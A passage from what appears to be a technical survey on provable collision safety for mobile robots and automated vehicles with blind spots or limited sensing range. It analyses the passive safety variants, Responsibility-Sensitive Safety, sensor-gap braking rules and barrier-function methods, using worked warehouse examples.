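The proof uses the invariant that, while the robot moves, the separation exceeds $v^2/2b + Vv/b$, which is just enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Braking preserves the invariant because the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap can. Acceleration preserves it too. For example, suppose the robot and the person are just over 3.58 m apart. In 0.2 s of acceleration, the robot moves 0.42 m and the person at most 0.30 m, which leaves just over 2.86 m. The robot now travels at 2.2 m/s, for which the invariant requires 1.21 + 1.65 = 2.86 m, so it can still stop in time.

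The subscript $\infty$ means that the test uses the larger of the separations along the two coordinate axes instead of the straight-line distance. Someone 5 m away along a diagonal is about 3.54 m away on each axis and fails the test, even though the straight-line distance is more than the required 3.58 m. Using the larger separation simplifies the arithmetic of the proof and errs towards caution.

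Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions for imperfect robots. A position error of up to $\Delta_p$ adds $\Delta_p$ to the required distance. If a slippery floor can halve the braking force, the distance in the example grows from 3.58 m to 6.44 m. In another version, the person may change speed and direction at any moment between the robot's decisions. All these proofs assume errors of known size in data the robot has, so they do not cover a person who is missing from the data.

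### Applying passive safety at the blind corner

The passive safety test requires a position for every obstacle, but the robot cannot measure the position of someone behind the shelf. A cautious designer can run the test against the nearest point where a person could be hidden. In the simplified corner of the previous section, when the scanner is $d$ metres short of the shelf's end, the nearest hidden point on the walking line is $d+1$ metres ahead and $1+1/d$ metres to the side. The larger of these distances is smallest at $d=1$, where both equal 2 m.

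With the same braking, acceleration and reaction time, the robot can pass a 2 m test only at speeds below about 1.1 m/s. It therefore has to slow down from 2 m/s as it approaches, and the theorem then also covers the person the robot cannot see. The calculation assumes that hidden people keep to the walking line and stay within the 1.5 m/s limit.

### Leaving the other person room to stop

Passive safety places no condition on where the robot stops. The robot could halt across the mouth of the cross-aisle, half a metre in front of someone who is walking too fast to avoid it, and still satisfy the property. Passive friendly safety adds the other party's reaction and braking distances to the test:

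$$\tau V + \frac{V^2}{2b_o}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the person's longest reaction time, and $b_o$ is their weakest braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 2 m/s², the extra distance is 0.75 + 0.56 = 1.31 m, so the total in the example becomes 4.89 m.

The proof also has to establish something about the person. Once the robot has stopped, the formula

$$\langle obstacle \rangle\,(\|p_r-p_o\|>0 \wedge v_o=0)$$

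must hold. The angle brackets mean that at least one run of the obstacle's program ends in the stated condition, whereas the square brackets used earlier covered all runs. The person therefore has some way of stopping without contact, although they may not take it. Mitsch and colleagues have in mind people who come round corners without looking but try to stop once they see the robot.

The property is stricter than passive safety, and it also requires the designer to know more about people. A worker pushing a loaded trolley slows down less quickly than someone walking without one. If the designer took $b_o$ from measurements of pedestrians, the theorem would not cover the worker.

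### Passive orientation safety

Under passive safety, a robot may have to stop because of someone it is driving away from. If a person is walking 3 m behind the example robot, the 3.58 m test fails and the robot has to brake, even though it is moving faster than the person. A robot without a rear sensor could not run the test for that person. Passive orientation safety addresses both problems by making the robot responsible only for what is in its view.

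The definition needs three new quantities. The variable $Visible$ is positive if the obstacle was visible when the robot chose its current curve, and zero or negative otherwise. The angle $\gamma$ is the width of the field of view, half of it on each side of the robot's heading. The angle $\beta$ measures how far the robot has travelled round its current circular arc. It starts at zero and grows at the rate at which the robot turns. The safety property, formula (42) in the paper, is

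$$v \neq 0 \rightarrow \big(\|p_r-p_o\|>0 \ \vee\ (Visible \le 0 \wedge |\beta| < \gamma)\big).$$

The robot counts as safe if, while it moves, either it does not touch the obstacle, or the obstacle was out of view when the robot chose its curve and the robot is still inside the region it saw at that time. In the second case, a collision does not count as a safety violation.

To satisfy the formula, the robot applies the passive safety test only to obstacles with $Visible > 0$. It must also be able to stop inside the region it saw, which Mitsch and colleagues express as

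$$\gamma|r| > D,$$

where $r$ is the radius of the curve, $\gamma$ is in radians and $D$ is the stopping distance from static safety. The left-hand side comes from the geometry of a circle. A robot that has gone through an angle $\beta$ of its arc lies at an angle $\beta/2$ from its original heading, as seen from its starting point. The edge of the view is $\gamma/2$ from that heading, so the robot crosses it when $\beta=\gamma$, after travelling $\gamma|r|$ along the arc.

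In the example, the robot must stay more than 3.58 m from any visible person who may move, and its stopping arc is 1.63 m. A 90° view is $\pi/2$ radians, so the turning radius must exceed $1.63/(\pi/2)$, or about 1.04 m. With a 30° view, the minimum would rise to about 3.11 m. With the MiR100's 270° scanner, it would fall to about 0.35 m.

### What the visibility condition leaves open

Whenever the robot chooses a new curve, the program assigns $Visible$ an arbitrary value instead of calculating it from the positions of the robot, the obstacle and the shelf. As with the unconstrained percepts of Dennis and colleagues in the previous section, this makes the theorem general. It holds for any sensor layout and any arrangement of shelves, but it proves nothing about the geometry of occlusion. $Visible$ can be zero even for a person standing in the open 1 m ahead, so the theorem also covers missed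 detections, but only by exempting the robot from responsibility for them.

The model does not link $Visible$ to $\gamma$. Mitsch and colleagues describe passive safety as the special case in which $\gamma$ is infinite. In that case $|\beta|<\gamma$ is always true, so the formula still permits a collision with any obstacle marked invisible. Recovering passive safety also requires every obstacle to be visible.

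The stopping rule limits the angle of the robot's path but not its length. A straight line is a circle of infinite radius, so $\gamma|r|$ is infinite and the robot passes the test at any speed. Suppose the scanner reaches only 1 m and a pallet stands 1.2 m straight ahead. The example robot needs 1.63 m to stop, so it may hit the pallet. Formula (42) still holds, because the pallet was out of view and $\beta$ is zero. Mitsch and colleagues state that the robot enters only places it can see, but the inequality does not guarantee this for a sensor of limited range. A designer could also require the stopping distance to be shorter than the range $R$. In the example, $R$ would have to exceed 1.63 m for stationary objects and 3.58 m for people who may be walking towards the robot.

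The printed model also resets the angle $\beta$ to zero in every control cycle, whereas according to the text it resets when the robot chooses a new curve. In 0.2 s the example robot turns by at most about 23° on its tightest permitted curve. With a 90° view and a reset in every cycle, $|\beta|<\gamma$ would therefore always hold, and the property would no longer indicate whether the robot had left the region it originally saw.

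The definition depends heavily on its side conditions. If someone covers all the robot's sensors, so that $Visible$ is never positive, the robot can drive in a straight line through anything in its way without violating the property. The previous section's result that losing sight can never add verified plans doesn't apply here, because it requires a fixed meaning of "safe" and this meaning changes with the view. Replacing a 270° scanner with a 90° one removes half the circle from the robot's responsibility, so a person 1 m to its side, who would have forced it to brake before, now has no effect. The only added requirement is that the robot make wider turns.

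### Three collisions

Suppose two robots drive side by side, 1 m apart, each with a 30° forward view. Both turn inwards on arcs of 4 m radius at about 2 m/s. Each can stop within the permitted arc of 2.09 m, and neither can see the other. They collide after about a second, when each has turned 29°. Both robots satisfied passive orientation safety, so neither is at fault under the definition. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that robots with narrow views can collide this way. They note that the problem disappears if the robots can see lane markings that keep their paths apart, or if every robot and obstacle sees the full 180° in front of it.

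The definition works better when the robot is struck from behind. The person following can see the robot and keep their distance, while the robot may have no rear-facing sensor. Road traffic rules also usually hold the follower responsible. However, the model lets the robot brake at any time without considering anyone close behind. If it brakes suddenly, someone pushing a trolley 1 m behind may be unable to stop, and the definition would still place the fault with them.

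The blind corner is the hardest case because the shelf prevents the person and the robot from seeing each other. Even a person in the open may not be able to tell that a round robot's scanner misses a quarter of the circle, or which quarter. Mitsch and colleagues recommend the definition for structured spaces, such as roads with lanes, where others can easily work out the robot's path and the region it observes. Their guarantee that no collision happens while the robot moves requires every obstacle outside that region to avoid interfering, which a person behind a shelf can't knowingly do.

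It is also unclear whether the person behind the shelf counts as visible. When the robot is 2 m from the end of the shelf, the nearest hidden point on the walking line lies about 27° from its heading, well inside a 90° field of view. If the designer sets $Visible$ by angle alone, the person counts as visible and the robot has to keep a safe distance from someone it cannot detect. If the designer sets it by what the scanner detects, the robot can pass the corner at 2 m/s, whereas the cautious version of passive safety allowed only about 1.1 m/s.

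### Responsibility as a specification

The argument for assigning responsibility by field of view is that a duty should fall on someone able to carry it out. A robot and the people around it can each avoid what they see. If their duties together cover every possible collision, each party can verify its own share without predicting what the others will do.

The best-known version of this idea for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care to avoid harming others. They argue that no car can guarantee absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. They aim instead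 for a car that never causes an accident and compensates for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

RSS defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

$$v_r\rho + \frac{A\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+A\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $A$ is the greatest acceleration during that time, $b$ is the braking the rear car must achieve, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking it may expect from the car in front. With $\rho=\varepsilon$, the first three terms add up to exactly the static safety distance of Mitsch and colleagues, or 1.63 m in the example. The last term subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop. Passive safety instead adds the distance that a person could walk towards the robot.

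When the distance is no longer safe, the situation is dangerous and each car must make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than $A$ during the response time and must then brake at $b$ or more. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. RSS thus covers the abrupt stop that passive orientation safety ignores. A car is responsible for an accident if it failed to make its proper response.

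*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework's logic, supports claims about liability by explaining that the rules for proper behaviour are precise enough to check mathematically, so a record of compliance is strong evidence that a car acted responsibly. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the definition for cars that receive information with a delay, under which a car that follows the policy is never responsible. But the two cars may disagree about when the danger began, and it is no longer obvious that every accident has such a moment.

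### Hidden road users in RSS

One of the five basic rules of RSS is to be careful where visibility is limited, and failing to see another road user is not a sufficient excuse for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line between the car and another road user. From then on, the ordinary rules apply. Before then, the car must assume that any hidden position may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless this assumption would produce what they call an unreasonable situation.

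RSS makes the exception because assuming the full worst case would bring traffic to a halt. A car joining a main road past a building could never pull out, since a hidden car might be approaching fast enough to hit it. RSS sets limits on the speeds of hidden road users, which can depend on the location and on who has priority. The joining car has to approach slowly enough to be safe from anyone within the limits. It must also keep to the limits, since others may be unable to see it.

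RSS applies the same exception to a child hidden behind a parked car. A moving car may assume that the child will not step into its path when it is too close to stop, which has a similar effect to treating the child as absent. At the warehouse corner, what counts as safe depends on one parameter, the designer's assumption about hidden people. If the designer assumes that a hidden person may walk out at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to slow down. If the designer assumes that nobody will step out in front of the robot, it can keep its speed and is not responsible for hitting someone who does.

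The other kind of unreasonable situation arises from someone else's improper driving. Suppose car A follows car B on a motorway, and B swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car C, which A then hits. To prevent this, A would need enough room to stop for a hidden stationary car, about 45 m at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this impractical, so they let A assume that B is responding properly to anything ahead of it. They accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party, since A broke no rule and B was not in the collision.

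They also claim to prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, even with occlusions. The proof assumes that whatever hides two road users from each other is itself a road user, who must respond properly to both. This step therefore does not cover the blind corner, where a shelf or a building blocks the view. Safety there depends on the assumed speed limits and on whether hidden people keep to them.

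### What the injured person gains

A rule about fault can settle who pays after a collision, but proving that the car was not responsible does not protect the person it hits. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) reports that crashes involving pedestrians have the highest fatality rate of all groups in the United States road safety agency's classification, and that these crashes account for 58% of fatal crashes near intersections in San Francisco. Three of the crash types it analyses involve a pedestrian hidden by a neighbouring vehicle. Passive safety at least ensures that the robot has stopped before contact, which reduces the force of the impact, whereas passive orientation safety permits contact at full speed.

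Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, raise the related objection that RSS primarily aims to exclude responsibility, whereas a safety case has to show that no unreasonable risk remains. They also find its treatment of hidden pedestrians contradictory. RSS publications reject as too defensive the assumption that someone could emerge from any occlusion. Yet one of them says that a car escapes responsibility for hitting an emerging pedestrian only if it stops accelerating from the moment of exposure and its average speed between exposure and collision is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that meeting these conditions may require driving at less than 10 km/h near occlusions, before anyone has appeared.

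In the warehouse, the speed condition is much more demanding than assuming that nobody will step out. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s when a person walking at 1.5 m/s comes into view. It holds its speed for 0.2 s and then brakes at 2 m/s². Its average speed since the person came into view falls below 1.5 m/s only after about 0.85 s. If contact comes sooner, the robot is responsible, although it braked as hard as it could. To avoid responsibility for the closest encounters, it would have to approach the corner at less than 1.5 m/s.

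Whether a designer may assume that nobody will step out is partly a legal question. Graubohm and colleagues describe a German principle of trust, under which drivers may expect pedestrians to obey traffic rules to some extent. The principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement, and not children, who fit behind quite small obstacles and may not know the rules. The RSS assumption about a child behind a parked car therefore goes beyond what this principle allows. Standard tests also use a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h, although even young children can run twice as fast. However, Graubohm and colleagues observe that even careful drivers rarely slow to a crawl beside every parked car.

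Another objection, raised in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that RSS can hold a car responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helps other road users. The paper proposes measuring causal responsibility by how much one party's movement reduces the actions open to another. At the corner, a robot arriving at 2 m/s leaves the person fewer ways to avoid it than one arriving at 1 m/s, even if neither has broken a rule. Such a measure could compare approach speeds, but it would not by itself determine which speed is acceptable.

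Both sides of the dispute agree that engineers should not settle the assumptions alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters of RSS, and Graubohm and colleagues call for a broad public consensus. European rules already include one requirement that applies regardless of fault. Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a vehicle to reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some scenarios, because the pedestrian may emerge too close for the vehicle to react and brake.

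## Blind spots between sensors and short sensing range

A sensor's range limits how fast a robot can safely drive, because the robot must be able to stop for anything that comes into range. In the worst case, a person is just beyond the scanner's reach and walking straight towards the robot. Suppose the robot drives at a constant speed $v$, takes up to $\varepsilon$ seconds to react and then brakes at rate $b$, while the person walks at no more than $V$. The robot stops before contact if its range $R$ satisfies

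$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{Vv}{b}+\varepsilon(v+V)\le R.$$

This is the passive safety test of the previous section without the allowance for acceleration. Solving it for the speed gives

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(V+\varepsilon b)^2+2b(R-\varepsilon V)}-(V+\varepsilon b).$$

For the warehouse robot, with $b=2$ m/s² and $\varepsilon=0.2$ s, the highest safe speeds are:

| Range | Stationary obstacles only | People moving at up to 1.5 m/s | People moving at up to 3 m/s |
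|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 4 m | 3.6 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 8 m | 5.3 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

Cutting the sensing range from 4 m to 2 m reduces the robot's permitted speed by about a third among shelves and by almost half among walking people. With a range of 0.3 m it cannot drive at all, because a person covers that distance before the robot reacts. Slow software also reduces the permitted speed. If the reaction time rises to 0.5 s, the speed permitted with a 4 m range falls from 2.4 m/s to 1.9 m/s.

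The formula measures range from the front of the robot, so a scanner mounted 0.4 m behind the front bumper loses 0.4 m of usable range. It also assumes that the sensors cover every direction from which someone could approach, but the sensors on many cheap robots cannot.

### A brake that can overrule the planner

Small robots often carry a ring of narrow infrared or ultrasound sensors with gaps between them. Engineers leave these gaps because sensors placed close together interfere with one another and a wide-angle laser scanner adds thousands of dollars to the price, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*. The robot could stop repeatedly and swivel to sweep the gaps, but that wastes time and power. Their method instead lets the robot keep driving and relies on assumptions about the shapes of obstacles.

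Their method uses the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, unverified "advanced controller" with a simple, verified "baseline controller". The advanced controller can be any navigation program, however faulty. The baseline controller applies the brakes fully. A decision module checks the situation every $\Delta t$ seconds and chooses which controller drives the robot.

A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the robot safe from there. The decision module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if every state the robot could reach before the next check, under any commands from the advanced controller, is recoverable. The proof therefore does not require analysing the navigation program.

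For this check, the module needs the region the robot could reach before the next check. If only a top speed $v_{\max}$ is known, this region is a disc of radius $v_{\max}\Delta t$. Phan and colleagues enlarge it by the braking distance $v_{\max}^2/2b$ to get the safety region for stationary obstacles. For passive safety, they add $V(\Delta t+v_{\max}/b)$, the distance a moving obstacle could cover before the robot stops. The resulting radius is the left-hand side of the range formula, with $\Delta t$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For passive friendly safety, they also add the obstacle's reaction and braking distances.

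At run time, the module uses the sensor readings to work out where obstacle points could be. If any possible point lies inside the safety region, the module switches control to the brakes.

The disc is conservative because it extends as far behind the robot as in front. Phan and colleagues also compute a tighter region from the limits on each wheel's speed and acceleration. They divide the possible wheel speeds into small intervals and use a reachability tool, HyCreate, to compute a region in advance for each combination of intervals. The decision module then looks up the region for the current wheel speeds.

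### Where a corner can hide between two beams

The simulated robot in the paper has eight sensors, each covering 5°, with 40° gaps between them, so together they cover a ninth of the circle. If two neighbouring sensors both detect an obstacle 4 m away, a corner of that obstacle could project towards the robot between the beams. How far it projects depends on how sharp it is.

Let $O$ be the robot's position. The construction places a point $A$ on the outer edge of one sensor's cone and a point $A'$ on the outer edge of its neighbour's, at the measured distances. The points are on the outer edges because each sensor reports a single distance for its whole cone. The angle between $OA$ and $OA'$ is $\beta=40°+2\times5°=50°$.

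If the sides of a corner at $C$ pass through $A$ and $A'$, its internal angle is $\angle ACA'$. If all obstacle corners have internal angles of at least $\alpha$, then $C$ can lie only where $\angle ACA'\ge\alpha$. By the inscribed angle theorem, circular arcs through $A$ and $A'$ bound this region. For right-angled corners, the region is the disc with diameter $AA'$.

When both distances equal $d$, the nearest point of the region to the robot is at distance

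$$d\,\frac{\sin\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}}{\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}}.$$

With $\alpha=90°$ and $\beta=50°$, this distance is $0.48d$, so a corner could be only 1.9 m away when both readings are 4 m. With 70° corners, the distance falls to 1.2 m. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, it is zero, so a corner could reach the robot without touching either beam. Phan and colleagues therefore require $\alpha>\beta$, and they also limit $\beta$ to at most 60°.

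The method needs a minimum edge length, $l_{\min}$, as well as a minimum corner angle, because a small box could otherwise fit entirely inside the gap between sensors. If a sensor measures a distance greater than $l_{\min}$, or detects nothing, the construction places its point at $l_{\min}$. Detecting nothing rules out an edge there only if the sensor's range is at least $l_{\min}$.

This cap can limit speed more than range does. Suppose the smallest obstacle in the warehouse is a loaded pallet measuring 0.8 m by 1.2 m. The construction then never uses a distance above 0.8 m, and a pallet corner could be 0.39 m away without touching a beam. To stop within 0.39 m, the warehouse robot can drive at no more than about 0.9 m/s. With gap-free sensors and a range of 4 m, it could pass the same pallets at 3.6 m/s. Extending the range of the eight sensors wouldn't raise the 0.9 m/s limit, because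 it comes from the gaps between them.

When only one of two neighbouring sensors detects something closer than $l_{\min}$, the check only compares that sensor's reading with a threshold that engineers can calculate in advance. For eight sensors, right-angled corners, edges of at least 80 cm and a safety disc of 8 cm, the threshold is about 12.5 cm. The robot brakes at that reading, even though the detected edge is 4.5 cm outside the disc, because a corner may be closer.

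Phan and colleagues also assume that when two neighbouring sensors both detect an obstacle, it is the same obstacle. This assumption fails in ordinary surroundings such as a warehouse aisle, where two neighbouring beams may hit shelves on opposite sides.

### Why the switching rule is sound

The proof has two parts, both by contradiction. The first shows that an empty safety region is enough. Suppose no obstacle point is inside the passive safety region, but an obstacle point that starts at $B$ hits the robot at $C$ while the robot is still moving. The collision happens within $\Delta t+v_{\max}/b$ seconds, so $B$ is at most $V(\Delta t+v_{\max}/b)$ from $C$. The point $C$ lies in the region where the robot could drive and brake. The passive safety region contains everything within that distance of $C$, so it contains $B$, which contradicts the assumption. (The appendix in which Phan and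 colleagues give the proof prints the braking distance as $v_{\max}/2b$, but the argument needs $v_{\max}^2/2b$.)

The second part shows that if the sensor check passes, the safety region is empty. Suppose the check finds no overlap between the safety region and the possible corner positions, but an obstacle point $C$ lies in the safety region between two beams. The triangle $OAA'$ has two sides no longer than $l_{\min}$ and an angle of at most 60° between them, so it is too small to contain a whole obstacle edge. It therefore contains at most one corner, $D$.

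In the case where neither sensor reports anything closer than $l_{\min}$, the two sides of that corner must leave the triangle through the line $AA'$, at points $E$ and $E'$. Otherwise they would cross a beam and the sensor would report them. The angles then satisfy

$$\angle ACA'\ \ge\ \angle ECE'\ \ge\ \angle EDE'\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

The first inequality holds because $E$ and $E'$ lie between $A$ and $A'$, and the second because $C$ lies within the corner, at least as close to the line as the corner's tip. The last inequality is the assumption about corner angles. So $C$ is both a possible corner position and in the safety region, which contradicts the check's finding of no overlap. Similar arguments cover the cases where one or both sensors report a shorter distance.

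Phan and colleagues tested the method in a Matlab simulator of the Quickbot, a small two-wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.715 m/s and a sensor range of 0.8 m. They placed an obstacle with a 70° corner in two difficult positions. In the first, one sensor detected an edge of the corner, but the neighbouring beam narrowly missed the other edge. In the second, the corner was between two beams and both sensors detected an edge. Both times, the robot stopped just before the corner entered the safety disc, so the rule was no more cautious than necessary in those positions. In another test, the robot stopped beside an obstacle when using the circular region but drove past it when using the tighter polygon.

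These are a few hand-picked simulations in which the obstacles satisfy the assumptions. The simulated robot also brakes at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary wheels can achieve on a level floor. If it braked at 2 m/s², the radius of its safety disc would be 20 cm instead of 8 cm.

### A thin pole between the beams

A square post 10 cm wide, standing in the middle of a 40° gap between beams, satisfies the corner condition because its corners are right angles. Only the minimum edge length excludes it. As the robot drives straight towards the post, the post stays between the beams until its face is about 14 cm from the centre of the sensor ring. The robot that passes pallets at 0.9 m/s needs 39 cm to react and stop, so it hits the post.

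The sensor readings before the collision are the same as they would be without the post, so they don't trigger the decision module to brake. The shape assumption has ruled out the possible world that contains the post, which is the real one. A designer could include the post by setting $l_{\min}$ to 10 cm, but the safety region would then have to fit within about 5 cm, and the warehouse robot could drive at only 0.2 m/s.

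People can also go undetected. One metre from the sensors, each gap is about 73 cm wide, so someone half a metre across can stand in it unnoticed. The passive safety version of the theorem covers moving obstacles, but they too must have sharp-edged outlines with long sides. At 2 m/s the warehouse robot needs a safety radius of 3.2 m, and an obstacle with right-angled corners would need edges at least 6.6 m long. No pedestrian and very few vehicles meet this condition. A person half a metre wide fills only about 9° of the view at 3.2 m, so the gaps would have to be narrower than that to ensure that a beam hits them.

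Phan and colleagues suggest that the method could also help a robot that had full coverage before losing a sensor. Whether it helps depends on how many sensors remain. If one of the eight sensors on the simulated robot failed, its neighbours would be 85° apart and $\beta$ would be 95°, above the permitted 60°. On a robot with 24 sensors covering 15° each, a single failure would give $\beta=45°$, which is within the limit.

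### Braking inevitable collision states

A safety guarantee that covers people cannot depend on the edge lengths of hidden objects. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, make no assumption about the shape of hidden objects and require only an upper bound on their speed. They start from an older concept, the inevitable collision state, which is a state from which the robot will eventually collide whatever it does. The concept is useless here in its original form. If a hidden person may walk anywhere, the region they could have reached grows until it covers the whole floor, and every state becomes an inevitable collision state.

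Bouraine and colleagues therefore consider only what happens until the robot stops. A state $s$ is a braking inevitable collision state if every way of braking from it leads to a collision before the robot is at rest:

$$\forall\,\tilde u_b\ \ \exists\, t\in[0,t_b):\quad \mathcal A\big(\tilde s(s,\tilde u_b,t)\big)\cap\mathcal B(t)\neq\emptyset.$$

Here $\tilde u_b$ is a braking manoeuvre that lasts $t_b$ seconds, and $\tilde s(s,\tilde u_b,t)$ is the robot's state after $t$ seconds of it. $\mathcal A$ is the floor area the robot occupies in that state, and $\mathcal B(t)$ is the region where an object could be by then. Avoiding all such states amounts to passive safety.

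The construction of $\mathcal B(t)$ treats every unseen point as a possible person and surrounds it with a disc that grows at the maximum speed $V$. The guarantee provably still holds if the software uses only the discs around points on the edge of the view, because anyone who starts deeper in the unseen region has to cross the area covered by those discs before reaching the robot.

Checking a braking manoeuvre through time is less cautious than drawing a disc around the robot. When the warehouse robot brakes from 2 m/s in a straight line, it must be able to see at least 2.5 m ahead, because it travels 1 m while a person could move 1.5 m towards it. Behind it, 0.5 m is enough, because the robot moves away from the person as it brakes. The disc would require the same distance in both directions.

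The difference matters at the blind corner, where the cautious version of passive safety in the previous section limited the robot to about 1.1 m/s. That version measured the distance to the nearest hidden point on the walking line. Suppose the robot continues at 2 m/s for 0.2 s and then brakes. In the tightest position, about 1.4 m before the end of the shelf, it stops 1.98 m from that nearest hidden point. The person could have walked only 1.8 m in that time, so the robot can keep its speed of 2 m/s.

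That calculation treats the robot and the person as points. If their combined half-widths are 0.55 m, the limit is about 1.7 m/s. The calculation also assumes that people stay 1 m beyond the end of the shelf. Bouraine and colleagues allow a person anywhere on the edge of the view, including right beside the shelf's end, only 1 m from the robot's path. For a person there, the limit is about 0.9 m/s, even with both treated as points.

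Their navigation method, PassAvoid, applies the definition at fixed time steps. At each step, it samples possible commands and keeps those that avoid collision during the next step and end in a state from which the robot can still brake safely. A sample might miss every acceptable command, so PassAvoid always includes the first step of a braking manoeuvre already known to be safe. The rest of the manoeuvre is still safe after that step, so the same reasoning applies at the next one. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has an acceptable command.

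The software cannot check every possible braking manoeuvre. Leaving some out can only make it reject more states, because one of those left out might have worked. In one simulated example, Bouraine and colleagues used nine manoeuvres for a car-like robot, all at maximum deceleration but with different steering.

The definition also rules out collisions between two robots turning into each other, which passive orientation safety allowed. If both use PassAvoid with correct speed bounds, neither can be moving when they touch, so they never collide. But a robot surrounded by unseen space may satisfy the definition by standing still. The follow-up paper, *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, adds a planner that repeatedly computes a passively safe stretch of path towards the goal.

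PassAvoid assumes that the robot's whole body lies inside the area it sees. A ring of sensors with gaps violates this assumption, because the unseen wedges extend to the robot itself. If every point in those wedges could be a person, one could already be touching the robot. Every moving state would then be a braking inevitable collision state, so the robot could never start moving. Phan and colleagues avoid this problem only through their assumptions about shape.

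### Treating the edge of the view as an obstacle

Many recent methods use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive or zero where the robot is safe. The controller has to satisfy

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ (unrelated to the corner angle). The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. At each moment, an optimisation program finds the command that meets the condition and differs least from what the planner wanted.

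Engineers usually construct $h$ from a known map. In *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Control Barrier Functions for Safety*, Safari and Hoagg (2023) construct it as the robot drives, using a new scan every 0.2 s. Around each detected point they place an ellipse that extends to the scanner's maximum range of 5 m, covering the space hidden behind the obstacle. For a robot with a 100° field of view, they also place ellipses at 400 points along the edge of the view, so the controller avoids that edge as it would a wall.

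A robot with a narrow view could hardly turn if it used only its latest scan, because the space beside it would always count as blocked. Safari and Hoagg therefore combine several recent scans, six in the narrow-view simulation, and treat a point as safe if any of them showed it to be free. They use smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, so the barrier changes gradually when a new scan replaces an old one. Both approximations underestimate the safe region.

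They prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe if each scan correctly identifies a safe area and the command can always influence the barrier. In simulation, the robot reached all three goals with a 360° view and all three with a 100° view, without a collision.

The theorem does not limit how hard the robot can brake. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the edge of its view is 0.5 m ahead, it has to brake at 4 m/s² to stop within that distance. The optimisation may output that deceleration even if the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The range formula at the start of this section accounts for the braking limit.

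The theorem also assumes that the safe area is fixed, so moving people cause the same problem as in Zalev's parking planner. In the narrow-view simulation, the barrier still gives full weight to a scan that is 1.2 s old when a new one arrives, by which time a person walking at 1.5 m/s could have moved 1.8 m. The ellipses along the edge of the view represent unseen walls and do not account for people who may step across it.

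### Turning the sensor before it is too late

SEAMLiS, the method for exploring drones described earlier, does include limits on braking. Kim and colleagues require a sensing range of

$$l_{\text{range}}\ \ge\ r_{\text{safe}}+\frac{v_{\max}^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the greatest deceleration. The safety radius $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the sum of the robot's radius, the obstacle's radius and a margin for errors. Unlike the range formula for people, this condition has no separate term for reaction time. At 1.5 m/s and with updates every 0.1 s, as in the simulations, a drone travels up to 15 cm between updates, and the error margin has to absorb that distance.

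Range alone does not help a drone that is facing the wrong way. SEAMLiS therefore finds the point where the planned path first leaves the space known to be free, and calculates a visibility margin:

$$h^{\text{vis}}=d_c-\frac{v_{\max}^2}{2a_{\max}}-\frac{v_{\max}}{\omega_{\max}}\,\Delta\theta_c.$$

The distance $d_c$ is the length of path up to that point, $\Delta\theta_c$ is the angle by which the point lies outside the field of view, and $\omega_{\max}$ is the drone's maximum turn rate. The last term is the distance the drone may travel while it turns the sensor towards the point. If the margin is zero or more, the drone can bring the point into view and still have a full braking distance left. For example, a drone flying at 1.5 m/s and turning at 1 radian per second needs 0.79 m to turn by 30°, in addition to its braking distance.

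The software switches between two ways of pointing the sensor, much as the Simplex architecture switches between controllers. Normally the drone faces wherever it will see the most unmapped space. At each update, the software predicts what would happen if the drone kept facing that way for a while and then turned to face its direction of travel. If the margin would stay non-negative throughout and the point would end up in view, the software lets the drone continue. Otherwise the drone turns towards its direction of travel immediately. A separate control barrier function keeps it away from other drones and from obstacles it has detected.

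The theorem states that the drones never hit a known obstacle, a hidden obstacle or each other. It assumes maps accurate to within the stated error, sufficient range and a non-negative visibility margin at the start. It also assumes that some acceleration always satisfies all the barrier conditions, and much of the guarantee depends on this. Kim and colleagues prove that full braking avoids a single obstacle detected in time, but not that the barrier conditions for several obstacles and drones can always be met together.

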